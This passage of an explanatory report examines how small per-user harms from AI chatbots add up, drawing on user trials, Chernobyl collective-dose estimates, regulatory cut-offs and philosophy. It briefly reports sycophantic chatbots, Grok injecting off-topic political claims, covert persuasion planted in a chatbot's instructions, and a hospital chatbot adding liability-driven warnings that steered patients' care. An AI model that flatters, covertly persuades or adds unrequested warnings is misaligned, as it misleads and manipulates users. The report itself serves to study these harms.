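Repetition had opposite effects on different outcomes. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Sadness at the end of a conversation grew by about 2 points a week, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Whether the effect seems to wear off or build up therefore depends on which outcome a researcher measures.

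An effect may also appear quickly and then level off. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a chatbot designed to agree with them, and others with a neutral one. The first group soon became more inclined than the second to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family, and this difference persisted without clearly growing. If harm follows this pattern, an assessor who counts hours of use will underestimate the harm to light users. However, the first group's feeling that the chatbot understood them kept growing. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social contacts than the second group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

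Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether a chatbot has a stronger effect on users it knows something about. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered the previous conversations, another had a profile of the user from a questionnaire, and a third had neither. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at about the same rate in all three groups. Memory could in principle turn many conversations into one long exposure, but it made no detectable difference to closeness in this study. However, participants' disclosure of personal details increased faster with the version that had memory.

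The trial could have missed small effects of personalisation, because Akbulut and colleagues designed it to detect differences of 0.30 SD. Five sessions are also too few to show whether closeness keeps rising or levels off. And since every participant used a chatbot, some of the increase may just be familiarity with a new product.

Benefits can grow with repetition too. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), participants used an app built to improve wellbeing about three or four days a week. Their positive emotions were 0.23 SD higher than a control group's after four weeks and 0.33 SD higher after six. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, but the upward trend was statistically significant.

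#### Taking the chatbot away

All these trials lasted six weeks or less, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and paid them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They also blocked the assistants in the participants' browsers.

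Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Some said they had begun asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The effect did not vary with how long people normally used AI each day, but it was larger among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. If years of use matter more than minutes a day, short trials with new users will miss much of the harm. But Zhao and colleagues could not randomise how long people had held their accounts, and early adopters may differ from others in ways unrelated to exposure.

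Multiplying a result like this by a billion is risky. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. Repeated surveys made it more precise, but judging by the standard error, a difference smaller than about 0.09 SD still would not have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.03 SD, the trial could have found either nothing significant or an effect at least three times too large. An assessor who collects only significant results from small trials will therefore tend to exaggerate small effects, and the total across all users by the same factor.

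A study that finds no effect may still have missed a small one. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health between people who used the warm and cold versions, but their 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so the study can't rule out a harm of 0.05 SD. That is five times as large as the harm that would push an extra million lonely people past the point where they need help.

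### Severe harm behind a small average

An average increase in loneliness of 0.01 standard deviations (SD) could mean that every user becomes 0.01 SD lonelier, or that one user in 100 becomes a full SD lonelier and nobody else changes. Both cases have the same total effect and would produce the same result in a trial that compares averages, but among a billion users the second would seriously harm 10 million people.

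Harms and benefits can also cancel out in the average. If a chatbot made 10% of its users 0.5 SD lonelier and another 10% 0.5 SD less lonely, average loneliness would not change, but the scores would be slightly more spread out. To detect that, researchers would need about 13,000 people in each group, which is easy for a large AI company but more than any of these trials had.

Kirk and colleagues tracked how each person's feelings changed over the month, not only the average. They found that 23% showed what they call signs of dependency, becoming sadder when conversations ended while liking the chatbot less. Using a warm version instead of a cold one led to one extra person showing this pattern for every 23 users. When users also had emotional conversations instead of political ones, it was one extra person for every 11.

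One in 23 of a billion users is about 43 million people, but this figure doesn't estimate how many people chatbots make dependent. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so their result cannot show how many people would have had the pattern without a chatbot. The pattern is also not a diagnosis. The study sorted all participants into four profiles by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell, so a person whose feelings barely changed could still count as showing signs of dependency.

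An average can also mix people who used a product with people who didn't. In an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw the doctor. Only 17% of those patients used it. Access reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. Chen and colleagues estimate that the reduction among patients who used the chatbot was 27 points. Applying the 27 points to everyone with access would overstate the total effect about sixfold, and applying the 4.6 points only to those who used the chatbot would understate it by the same factor.

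The reduction was also concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' views, and largely absent among those who insisted on their own authority. It is unclear whether the reduction harmed patients, because Chen and colleagues could not tell how many of the prescriptions not written would have been necessary.

### Elections and other tipping points

In Velez and colleagues' imaginary referendum, covert persuasion moved 1% of voters from one side to the other, which changes the gap between the sides by 2 points. As they accept, an effect of this size could matter in a close election, though it would not change any other result. The 1% figure applies only if every voter uses the chatbot. If only a third did, a third of 1% of voters would switch.

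An assessor usually does not know in advance how close an election will be. Suppose a chatbot favours a party that would otherwise lose 100 elections, by margins spread evenly between 0 and 20 points. If the chatbot shifts each margin by 2 points, it reverses about 10 results, and if it shifts each by 0.2 points, it reverses about one. The expected number of reversals is proportional to the size of the shift, so a linear model can be reasonable for many elections together, even though the result of any single election changes only if the shift is larger than the losing margin.

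A trial that randomises individual voters cannot measure these reversals, because both groups end up with the same government. Measuring them directly would require randomising whole electorates, and there are far too few electorates to detect a small effect. An assessor has to combine the measured shift in votes with a separate estimate of how often elections are close enough for that shift to change the result.

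### One update for all users

Errors that vary at random from user to user mostly cancel out when they affect a shared outcome. In the earlier example of the false story, 20,000 voters switched to the same candidate, which changed the gap between the candidates by 40,000 votes. If each switch had been equally likely to help either candidate, the gap would typically have changed by fewer than 300 votes.

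A widely used chatbot could push many people in the same direction, because millions of people talk to the same model under the same instructions. Velez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. In their own experiment, they covertly added a single paragraph to a chatbot's instructions, which pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions. A company could just as easily use this method to push everyone the same way.

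A chatbot can push users in one direction without anyone intending it. In the hospital experiment, the chatbot attached warnings to about 70% of its general mentions of medication and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservations about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' caution about legal liability. Patients' care shifted the same way, with fewer prescriptions and a rise of 2.7 percentage points in the share of visits that included tests. Individual doctors err in different directions, so some of their errors cancel out across a health system, whereas a chatbot that most patients consult pushes them all in the same direction.

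Shared behaviour also limits what a very large trial can prove. A test on 30 million users may measure the average effect of one version almost exactly. But if an assessor applies that result to an updated version that behaves differently, the error is the same for every user, and a larger trial of the old version would not reduce it.

A bad update is dangerous because it changes the chatbot in the same way for every user, but this also makes the change easier to detect. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. To measure the effect on users, however, a company needs to compare them with people who have not yet received the update. It could do this by releasing the update to a random half of users a few weeks early, instead of to everyone on the same day. The comparison would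 work at least for effects that appear within those weeks.

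## Where to stop adding: collective dose, boundaries and cut-offs

An assessor who has settled on an effect per person still has to decide whose effects to add up, and over how many years. These choices can greatly change the total. Projections of the eventual cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident include about 4,000, about 16,000 and as many as 60,000. Most of the variation comes from how many people each projection covers, rather than from disagreement about the dangers of radiation.

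### Three totals for one accident

The best-known figure comes from WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), a news release about a report by eight UN bodies and three governments. It opens with an estimate that up to 4,000 people could eventually die of radiation exposure. It gives the boundary of that estimate only further down. The figure covers about 600,000 people with the highest doses: cleanup workers from 1986 and 1987, evacuees, and residents of the most contaminated areas.

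Fairlie and Sumner (2006) called this selection manipulative at the least in *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)*, which a Green member of the European Parliament commissioned. One of the documents behind the news release also projected almost 5,000 deaths among 6.8 million people in less contaminated areas, which brings the total to about 9,000.

*The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2018) set the boundary at 40 European countries with 570 million people and projected about 16,000 deaths by 2065. The average European received about 0.5 mSv from the accident over 20 years, compared with about 20 mSv from natural sources. *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* (Baverstock and Williams, 2006) estimated a total of around 60,000 deaths, fewer than half of them in the officially contaminated areas.

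The last column of the table uses the same risk coefficient, 5.7% per sievert, for every row. In the first three rows, the collective dose is the population multiplied by the average dose.

| Who is counted | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Published projection of deaths | Implied risk per sievert | Deaths at 5.7% per sievert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 most exposed people | 40,000 | 4,000 | 10% | 2,300 |
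| The same, plus other contaminated areas (6 million) | 84,000 | 9,000 | 11% | 4,800 |
| Europe (570 million) | 285,000 | 16,000 | 5.6% | 16,000 |
| World (Fairlie and Sumner) | 600,000 | 30,000 to 60,000 | 5% to 10% | 34,000 |

The estimates of 4,000 and 60,000 deaths both use a risk of about 10% per sievert, so the fifteenfold gap between them comes entirely from the collective dose. The European projection of 16,000 uses little more than half that risk. At 10% per sievert, the same European doses would give about 28,500 deaths. Comparing 4,000 with 16,000 therefore understates the effect of the wider boundary, because the lower risk coefficient offsets part of the sevenfold rise in collective dose.

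Differences in method have a smaller effect. Fairlie and Sumner's range of 30,000 to 60,000 deaths comes from a single collective dose and varies only with the DDREF, the factor by which assessors reduce the risk seen at high doses. A DDREF of 2 gives a risk of 5% per sievert and 30,000 deaths, 1.5 gives 6.7% and 40,000, and no reduction gives 10% and 60,000. Estimates of the dose also differ. According to WISE International, a later TORCH report projected 40,000 deaths in Europe alone, two and a half times as many as Cardis and colleagues. Its collective dose was 1.4 times theirs and its risk coefficient was 1.8 times theirs. Together, these account for the whole difference.

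#### Redoing the calculation

Gronlund (2011), in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?*, used later dose estimates from the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). The coefficient, 0.057 cancer deaths per person-sievert averaged over men and women, comes from BEIR VII, the US report used for the CT projection.

| Region | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Deaths at 0.057 per person-sievert |
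|---|---|---|
| Former USSR | 156,000 | 8,900 |
| Rest of Europe | 163,000 | 9,300 |
| Rest of the world | 64,000 | 3,600 |
| Total | 383,000 | 21,800 |

Counting deaths only within the old Soviet border gives 8,900, and counting them across Europe gives 18,200. BEIR VII's range for the coefficient, 0.0265 to 0.122, gives a world total between 10,000 and 47,000. Gronlund's published total is higher, at 27,000, because she used a collective dose of 465,000 person-sieverts. Most of the extra seems to be the cleanup workers' dose, which she counted separately from that of the regional populations. The European projection by Cardis and colleagues also leaves these workers out, although they were among the people with the highest doses.

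The doses behind the last 3,600 deaths are extremely small. As a rough check, Fairlie and Sumner assumed that 4 billion people outside Europe each receive 0.025 mSv over 70 years, about 0.014 mSv of it from radioactive caesium on the ground and the rest from other substances and from food. That adds up to 100,000 person-sieverts, the same order of magnitude as the UN figure. A risk of 5% per sievert raises each person's lifetime risk by about 1 in 800,000, which gives 5,000 deaths across the 4 billion people.

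### The advice against such sums

The ICRP advises against this last step, calculating cancer deaths from trivial individual doses. Its 2007 recommendations, known as Publication 103, also call adding up very low doses over long periods inappropriate.

Yet the same recommendations keep LNT. Fairlie and Sumner had argued a year earlier that LNT makes it scientifically correct to estimate collective doses even when individual doses are very low. They suspected that some authorities disliked collective dose because anyone can use it to calculate a number of deaths.

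A better explanation for the ICRP's position is that a regulator can adopt LNT as a precaution without believing that it predicts the true number of deaths. If LNT is too pessimistic, a dose limit based on it protects people more than necessary, but a death toll based on it is too high. This defence would be stronger if the ICRP's coefficient were clearly pessimistic, but the coefficient already includes a DDREF of 2, and the study of nuclear workers found no sign that low doses do less harm per unit of dose.

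UNSCEAR addressed the question in 2012, after the UN General Assembly asked it to clarify when health effects can be attributed to radiation. In its report, the committee does not recommend estimating health effects by multiplying very low doses by large numbers of people when the added doses are no higher than natural background levels. That would rule out most of the European projection. But the committee accepts that public health bodies have to allocate resources and may need to project numbers of cases to compare their options. It allows this if they use the method consistently, take full account of the uncertainties and treat the projected cases as "notional".

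Readers who know only the first half of this advice can easily misuse it. Breakthrough Institute's *‘No Clinically Observable Effects’ From Fukushima Radiation* presents UNSCEAR's report as confirmation that doses below about 100 mSv are "no big deal". But when UNSCEAR's chair, Wolfgang Weiss, presented the report to the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, he said that effects below 100 mSv were biologically plausible too, according to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Resolution Endorsing Scientific Committee’s Intention to Conclude Assessment*.

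### Attributing past harm and inferring future risk

UNSCEAR's advice is based on a distinction between attributing past harm to an exposure and inferring the risk of future harm. Attribution requires showing that the exposure caused the harm, while inference means using knowledge from other people and other doses to estimate the probability that an exposure will cause harm.

As the dispute over CT scans showed, doctors usually cannot attribute one person's cancer to radiation. Scientists can attribute a rise in cancer across a population, but only if the rise is larger than chance and other uncertainties could explain. Thyroid cancer among children near Chernobyl passed this test easily. It normally affects about one child in a million each year, and according to Baverstock and Williams, by 1995 the excess in some areas of Belarus was about 200 times the normal rate. If *e* is the excess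 as a multiple of the normal rate, the share of cases that the exposure caused is

share caused = *e* / (1 + *e*)

With *e* at 200, that is 99.5%, so the accident caused almost all of those children's illnesses. For cancer deaths across Europe, the projected share is only about 0.01%, and Cardis and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could ever detect it in national cancer statistics. Even among the 600,000 most exposed people, WHO expected the projected increase of about 3% to be difficult to observe.

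A careful report would list observed and projected deaths separately, so that people don't present a projection as a body count. WHO's estimate of 4,000 Chernobyl deaths combines about 50 emergency workers who died of acute radiation sickness and nine children who died of thyroid cancer with 3,940 deaths projected by a model.

But the distinction concerns what anyone can prove, not how many people die. Suppose an assessor in 1985 had considered a reactor accident with the same doses as Chernobyl. The assessor could have inferred about 16,000 deaths in Europe. After the accident, nobody could have attributed those deaths to it, but the expected number would have been the same. Similarly, an assessor could infer the 100 yearly injuries from the chatbot in the earlier example but never attribute them to it.

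#### Uncertain does not mean zero

Supporters of collective dose reply that no other method yields a total. Cardis and colleagues looked for an increase in cancer in European statistics and found none that they could clearly attribute to Chernobyl, apart from thyroid cancer in the most contaminated regions. They concluded that any estimate of the overall burden has to come from models based on other populations. An assessor who refuses to use such a model has no estimate, and comparisons of options usually treat a missing estimate as zero.

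An estimate of zero deaths needs justification like any other. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the doses most Europeans received are harmless. If LNT would give 8,000 deaths among these people, the expected number is 1,600. To expect zero, the assessor would have to be certain that there is a threshold above all these doses.

Failing to observe an effect is weak evidence that there is none when nobody could have observed it. Baverstock and Williams warn that "no increase has been observed" often means that no adequate study has been done. They add that 20 years after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the only significant increases found in survivors were in leukaemia and thyroid cancer. These cancers now make up only a small part of the accepted harm.

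This reply justifies making the calculation but does not make the result reliable. The 95% range that Cardis and colleagues give for the 16,000 deaths runs from 6,700 to 38,000, and it excludes uncertainty about the shape of the response curve at very low doses. A sensible compromise is to publish the total in parts. The ICRP recommends splitting a widely spread collective dose into bands, each covering no more than two or three orders of magnitude of individual dose. For Chernobyl, readers could then see that the 4,000 estimated deaths are among people who received 66 mSv on average, within the range where studies of people have found effects, while thousands of other estimated deaths depend on doses of a fraction of a millisievert.

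Bands are not always possible, because much of the public's dose from radioactive releases comes through food, and nobody knows exactly who eats what. Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues (2009) point this out in *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK*, advice from Britain's Health Protection Agency. They suggest splitting the total by region instead, for example into Britain, Europe and the world, and giving the average dose in each. They agree with the ICRP that multiplying a full collective dose by a risk factor is misleading, but would still allow some estimates of health effects, for instance to judge whether a situation deserves a detailed study. An AI company could choose bands more easily than a radiation agency, because it has records of how much each person uses its product.

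### Cut-offs written into rules

Some rules go further and tell assessors to ignore small exposures. In 1990 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, issued a policy on radiation "below regulatory concern". It would have let the agency exempt a practice, such as sending slightly radioactive waste to an ordinary landfill, if it gave no individual more than 0.1 mSv a year. At 5% per sievert, each year of exposure at that level would add a risk of 5 in a million. For practices that distributed radioactive material widely, such as consumer products, the policy set a stricter provisional level of 0.01 mSv a year.

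The NRC used LNT to estimate the risk from such doses, rather than treating them as harmless, and judged that regulating it was not worth the effort. The policy also set a separate criterion for the collective dose from each practice, 10 person-sieverts a year, which corresponds to about one death every two years. A practice that gave tiny doses to an enormous number of people could therefore fail the collective criterion.

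States, environmental groups and members of Congress objected strongly, partly because people might be exposed to several exempt practices at once. The NRC suspended the policy in 1991, Congress revoked it in 1992 and the agency formally withdrew it in 1993. The policy had set a stricter level for consumer products to address multiple exposures, but this did not solve the problem. A person exposed to 100 such products at 0.01 mSv a year each would receive 1 mSv a year, the ICRP's full limit for the public.

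American consumer law starts from nearly the opposite position. In a 1980 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair business practices, defined a practice as unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the statement, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people".

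The FTC applied this idea to Orkin, a pest-control company that had promised customers a fixed yearly fee and then raised it. Orkin collected more than $7 million from about 200,000 customers, or roughly $35 each over several years. In 1988 a federal appeals court agreed that the injury was substantial. The FTC could act on the total even though few customers would have sued over $35.

The FTC's 1980 statement excludes "trivial or merely speculative" harms, and emotional effects ordinarily do not make a practice unfair. A chatbot that charged a billion users an extra dollar each without permission would fit the rule well, but one that made its users very slightly lonelier probably would not, however many it had. Adding up financial losses is also easier to defend than adding up suffering, because a dollar taken from one person can be compared with a dollar taken from another, whereas it is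 disputed whether imperceptible harms matter morally at all.

European data protection law sets no minimum level of harm for compensation, but it does not add up harms across people. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation for non-material damage, such as distress. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a claim against the Austrian postal service, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings. The court held that a claimant must have suffered damage, not just a breach of the rules, but that the damage need not reach any particular level of seriousness.

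Later that year, the court applied the same approach to data breaches. After hackers stole data about more than 6 million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, it ruled that a well-founded fear of misuse can be damage. In a German case about personal details that a town had put online for a few days, it confirmed that national courts may not dismiss a claim because the damage is slight. A purely hypothetical risk is not enough, however. In a 2024 case, a shop had handed a customer's documents to the wrong person and got them back within about half an hour. The court held that fear of misuse does not count as damage if nobody had learned the contents of the documents.

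Under this case law, what a company pays depends on how many people claim. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be appropriate for losing control of data in a leak from Facebook. If a leak affected 6 million people, the company would owe €600 million if all of them claimed €100, but €600,000 if one in a thousand did. Small harms therefore count because the law sets no minimum level of harm, but this doesn't ensure that anyone calculates their total.

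### A hundred products just below the cut-off

The main objection to cut-offs is that many exposures can each fall below the cut-off while their sum is far above it. Suppose 100 AI products each add 0.9 in a million to a person's yearly risk of serious injury, and the same billion people use all of them. Each product injures 900 people a year, and together they injure 90,000. A regulator that ignores any product adding less than one in a million would count none of these injuries, even though each user's total added risk is 90 in a million, or about 1 in 11,000.

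What the cut-off misses depends on what the regulator compares with it.

| What the regulator compares with the cut-off | Added risk or number of cases | Injuries counted |
|---|---|---|
| Each product's risk to a user | 0.9 in a million | 0 |
| Each developer's risk to a user, with one product per developer | 0.9 in a million | 0 |
| Each developer's risk to a user, with ten products per developer | 9 in a million | 90,000 |
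| Each user's total risk from all products | 90 in a million | 90,000 |
| Each product's total injuries, with a cut-off of 100 a year | 900 injuries | 90,000 |

A short formula gives the most that each rule can miss. If *c* is the cut-off, *N* the number of people and *m* the number of separate risks to each person that the regulator checks one at a time, then

largest uncounted harm = *c* × *N* × *m*

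In a population of a billion people, a cut-off of one in a million a year can miss up to 1,000 injuries a year if it applies to each person's total risk. It can miss up to 10,000 if it applies separately to each of ten developers, and up to 100,000 if it applies separately to each of 100 products. The number missed under a per-product cut-off has no upper limit, because companies can keep releasing new products.

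A cut-off per product also gives companies a reason to divide their products. An assistant that adds a risk of 5 in a million could become six apps for health, money, work and so on, each adding about 0.8 in a million. Cooper and colleagues repeat the ICRP's warning against splitting up radiation sources to avoid action or combining them to exaggerate the need for it. Britain treats a group of facilities as one source if it makes sense to manage their radioactive waste as a whole. Similarly, a regulator could treat apps as one product if they run on the same model and the same update would make all of them safer.

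Applying the cut-off per developer removes the incentive to split products within a company, but it treats the same harm differently depending on who owns the products. If ten developers with one product each merged, their combined products would exceed the cut-off although no user's risk had changed. Developers could also set up separate companies to stay below the cut-off.

Only a rule applied per person covers a user's total risk, but it is the hardest kind to apply. No developer knows which rival products its users have, and a regulator could find out only by collecting very intrusive records. Radiation protection handles a similar problem with two kinds of restriction. The ICRP's dose limit covers a person's total from all regulated sources, while lower "constraints" on single sources leave room for the others. An AI regulator could likewise divide an acceptable total risk among products,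 but it would have to guess how many products people will use. If the acceptable total were one in a million, divided equally among 100 products, each product could add only one in 100 million.

A regulator that compares each product's total injuries with a cut-off doesn't need to track people across products. The cut-off would cover all 100 products in the example and exempt a product with 1,000 users, which at the same risk would injure about one person every 1,100 years. But it would also exempt a product with ten users that gave each of them a 1 in 10 chance of serious injury, since that is only one expected case. The regulator would therefore also need a limit on individual risk. The NRC's abandoned policy combined both kinds of limit, so it is a better model than its reputation suggests.

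These figures assume that the risks add up. If the products cause harm in the same way, their combined harm may be greater than the sum of their separate harms. Suppose that each product takes up one minute a day and that harm begins only after half an hour. Each product is harmless on its own, but someone who uses all 100 is well above the threshold. Even good evidence of a threshold therefore does not justify a cut-off per product, because the threshold applies to a person's total exposure. If the risk instead grows with the square of total exposure, 100 equal exposures carry 10,000 times the risk of one, and the products injure 9 million people a year instead of 90,000.

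The "single incident" clauses in American AI laws have a similar weakness, because they apply a minimum to the harm from each incident and never add up the harm across incidents.

### How far into the future to count

A total also needs an end date. Fairlie and Sumner estimate that people in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia received about a third of their collective dose from Chernobyl in the first year and another third over the next nine, and will have received the rest by 2056. They complain that official reports use periods of one, 10, 20 or 70 years, which are often not clearly stated. They consider even 70 years too short, because half of the radioactive caesium remains after 30 years, and would prefer 300.

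Counting the years after 2056 would change the total little for caesium. If the dose fell only as fast as caesium decays, those years would add about a ninth to the 70-year total. The actual addition would probably be smaller, because caesium also sinks into the soil. Moving the boundary from the most exposed people to the whole of Europe made a far larger difference. The end date matters more for substances that last longer. Fairlie and Sumner estimate that radioactive carbon from Chernobyl, which has a half-life of 5,740 years, will eventually give the world's population 11,000 person-sieverts in doses far too small to measure.

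Cooper and colleagues would stop at 500 years when comparing ways to dispose of radioactive waste. They argue that nobody can predict how many people there will be thousands of years from now, where they will live or what they will eat. They do not think that future deaths matter less, and they doubt that assessors should discount them as economists discount future costs. Their cut-off is therefore based on ignorance, and it does little damage to a comparison of two options whose distant effects are equally unclear.

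AI products raise the opposite problem, because each version may last only months. Suppose a chatbot adds 3 in a million to each user's yearly risk of serious injury, and its developer replaces it every three months with an equally dangerous version. Each version adds only 0.75 in a million, so a regulator who applied a cut-off of one in a million to each version would count none of the injuries. If the regulator added up the versions over a year first, the count would be 3,000 among a billion users.

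## Whether many small harms can outweigh a few large ones

A total such as 3,000 injuries a year is useful only if it makes sense to add up harms to different people and compare the sum with other harms. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it does, mostly in cases involving headaches and other minor harms. They disagree much less about small risks of grave harm.

The chatbot in the earlier example, with its 1-in-10-million risk per user, seriously injures about 100 people a year. Their injuries are no milder because the risk was small and widely shared, so they are comparable to 100 injuries in a train crash. The philosopher Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, accepts this kind of reasoning, although he denies that any number of headaches could outweigh a death. He points out that an untreated cold can turn into a life-threatening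 lung infection. In a large enough population this will happen to somebody, and that person's claim to treatment counts in full. The same reasoning applies to the 16,000 deaths projected from Chernobyl. Critics can dispute the response curve behind the figure, but the small size of each person's risk is not in itself a moral reason to ignore those deaths.

### Judging risks before or after they fall

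There is less agreement among theorists who judge each person's risk beforehand (*ex ante*). Many of them are contractualists, who think that a policy is acceptable only if its supporters can justify it to each person individually. Suppose the chatbot's risk comes from a feature that saves each user an hour a year. At the start of the year nobody knows who will get hurt, so every user faces the same 1-in-10-million risk in return for an hour saved. Most people run larger risks on an ordinary car journey. When the risk is judged beforehand, nobody has a serious complaint, whether the chatbot has a thousand users or a billion.

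Judged by its results (*ex post*), the same feature leaves 100 people seriously injured so that others can save an hour each. Someone who thinks saved hours can never outweigh a serious injury would have to withdraw the feature. They would also have to oppose almost every other convenience with a billion users, because at that scale nearly anything injures somebody.

The ex ante approach avoids this result but depends heavily on ignorance about who will be harmed. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, imagines two laws. Under the first, the state picks two voters at random the day after the law passes and executes them. Under the second, it executes Fred and Barney, whose names it drew at random a few minutes before the vote. Norcross sees no moral difference between the laws. Yet in a state with 10 million voters, the first law gives each voter only a 1-in-5-million risk at the time of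 the vote. A contractualist can answer that the first law offers voters nothing in return, so any of them could reasonably reject it. That answer fails if the law also gives every voter a tax cut worth more to them than avoiding the risk.

Judging complaints beforehand does not always make them small. If all 100 injuries fall among 1,000 vulnerable users, each of them faces a 1 in 10 risk and has a very strong complaint. People who never use the chatbot but are put at risk by other people's use can also complain, since they gain nothing from it.

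#### Regulators who look only at the individual

Many American regulators base decisions on the risk to one highly exposed person. *Against "individual risk"* (Adler, 2005) gives three examples. The Environmental Protection Agency lists a carcinogen as hazardous waste if dumping it would give such a person a risk of death above 1 in 10,000. The Food and Drug Administration has traditionally tolerated certain carcinogens in food if the risk is below 1 in a million. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has generally treated the risk from a workplace carcinogen as significant only if it is above 1 in 1,000.

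Adler objects that these tests ignore the number of people at risk. He compares three hazards that each give everyone exposed a one-in-a-million risk of death. A waste dump affects 10,000 people, so there is a 99% chance that it kills nobody. A workplace toxin affects a million workers and kills one on average. A chemical in the drinking water of 100 million people kills about 100. A regulator who ignores risks of up to one in a million treats all three alike. Adler concludes that regulators should use expected deaths or another measure that accounts for population size.

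An ex ante theorist could defend the regulators where the cost of protection rises with the number of people. If cleaning the water costs $5 a person, each person pays the same amount for the same protection in a village as in a large country. But a software developer can often correct a fault once for all users. Suppose a correction costs $10 million and removes a 1-in-a-million risk of death for each user. With 10,000 users, it costs $1,000 each, or $1 billion per death prevented. With 100 million users, it costs 10 cents each, or $100,000 per death prevented. Ignoring the number of users is therefore a worse mistake for a chatbot than for a waste dump, even for someone who judges every risk from the individual's point of view.

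### Harms too small to notice

Harms that are certain but trivial are harder to weigh, because there may be nobody who suffers anything grave. Parfit (1984) offers one argument for counting them. In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* on "mistakes in moral mathematics", he argues that people are wrong to ignore the effects of their acts merely because they are small or imperceptible.

Parfit imagines 1,000 torturers with 1,000 victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch 1,000 times on a machine attached to one victim. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all 1,000 machines. The victims end up in the same pain, although no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit argues that these "Harmless Torturers" still act wrongly, because together they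 cause severe suffering.

Norcross argues that an imperceptible change can still make someone worse off, against the possible objection that it is no change at all. The argument uses a similar case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man accepts $10,000 for each of 1,000 imperceptible increases in an electric current. The man is not screaming at the start but is by the end, which could not happen if no increase made any difference. Some of the increases must therefore make him worse off, even if he cannot tell which.

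Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raised this question about the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, India. Besides killing some people and making others sick, these disasters allegedly caused many people slight harms that they could not perceive.

Parfit's example supports adding up many small effects on the same person. It applies if 100 AI products each make the same users imperceptibly lonelier until those users are very lonely. It does not settle the case of the chatbot that wastes a minute of each user's time every week, because none of its users is severely harmed, as the torturers' victims are.

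### From headaches to a death

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), contains a well-known example that weighs small harms to many people against a large harm to one. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If his rescuers wait an hour for the match to end, his injury will not get worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. No single viewer has a complaint comparable to Jones's, and nobody experiences the viewers' combined disappointment. Bertram doubts that most people would agree.

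Norcross defends the opposite view, that enough mild headaches are worse than a death. His argument is a chain:

1. One death is less bad than some number of severe mutilations.
2. Those mutilations are less bad than a larger number of some slightly lesser injury.
3. The same holds at each further step, down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches.
4. If A is less bad than B, and B is less bad than C, then A is less bad than C. This property is called transitivity.
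5. Therefore one death is less bad than some finite number of mild headaches.

Each opponent has to reject something in the chain or deny that it has the practical consequences Norcross draws from it.

| Position | What it rejects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Death is worse than any number of lesser harms | Step 1 | One death would be worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe |
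| The worst harm to one person always takes priority | Steps 1 to 3 | One sprained ankle would outweigh billions of headaches |
| "Worse than" is not transitive | Step 4 | There may be a worse and a better alternative to every option, with no best one |
| Nobody can rank headaches against a death | That one of the two must be worse, or equally bad | It gives no reason to prevent the death rather than the headaches |
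| Killing is wrong even when it improves the outcome | Only the inference that one may kill to prevent headaches | It does not help someone who must choose whom to save |
| Small claims do not count when a life is at stake | The use of steps 1 to 4 to decide between a death and headaches | The right choice can depend on an option that nobody will choose |

The philosopher Larry Temkin argues against transitivity with a chain of cases within one very long life. It starts with two years of torture. At each step the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long, which makes the life worse. After 24 steps the person has a mild hangnail for more than 32 million years, yet Temkin thinks this is better than the torture. Norcross does not trust anyone's intuition about a life so long that two years of it are proportionally equivalent to 2.6 minutes of an 80-year life.

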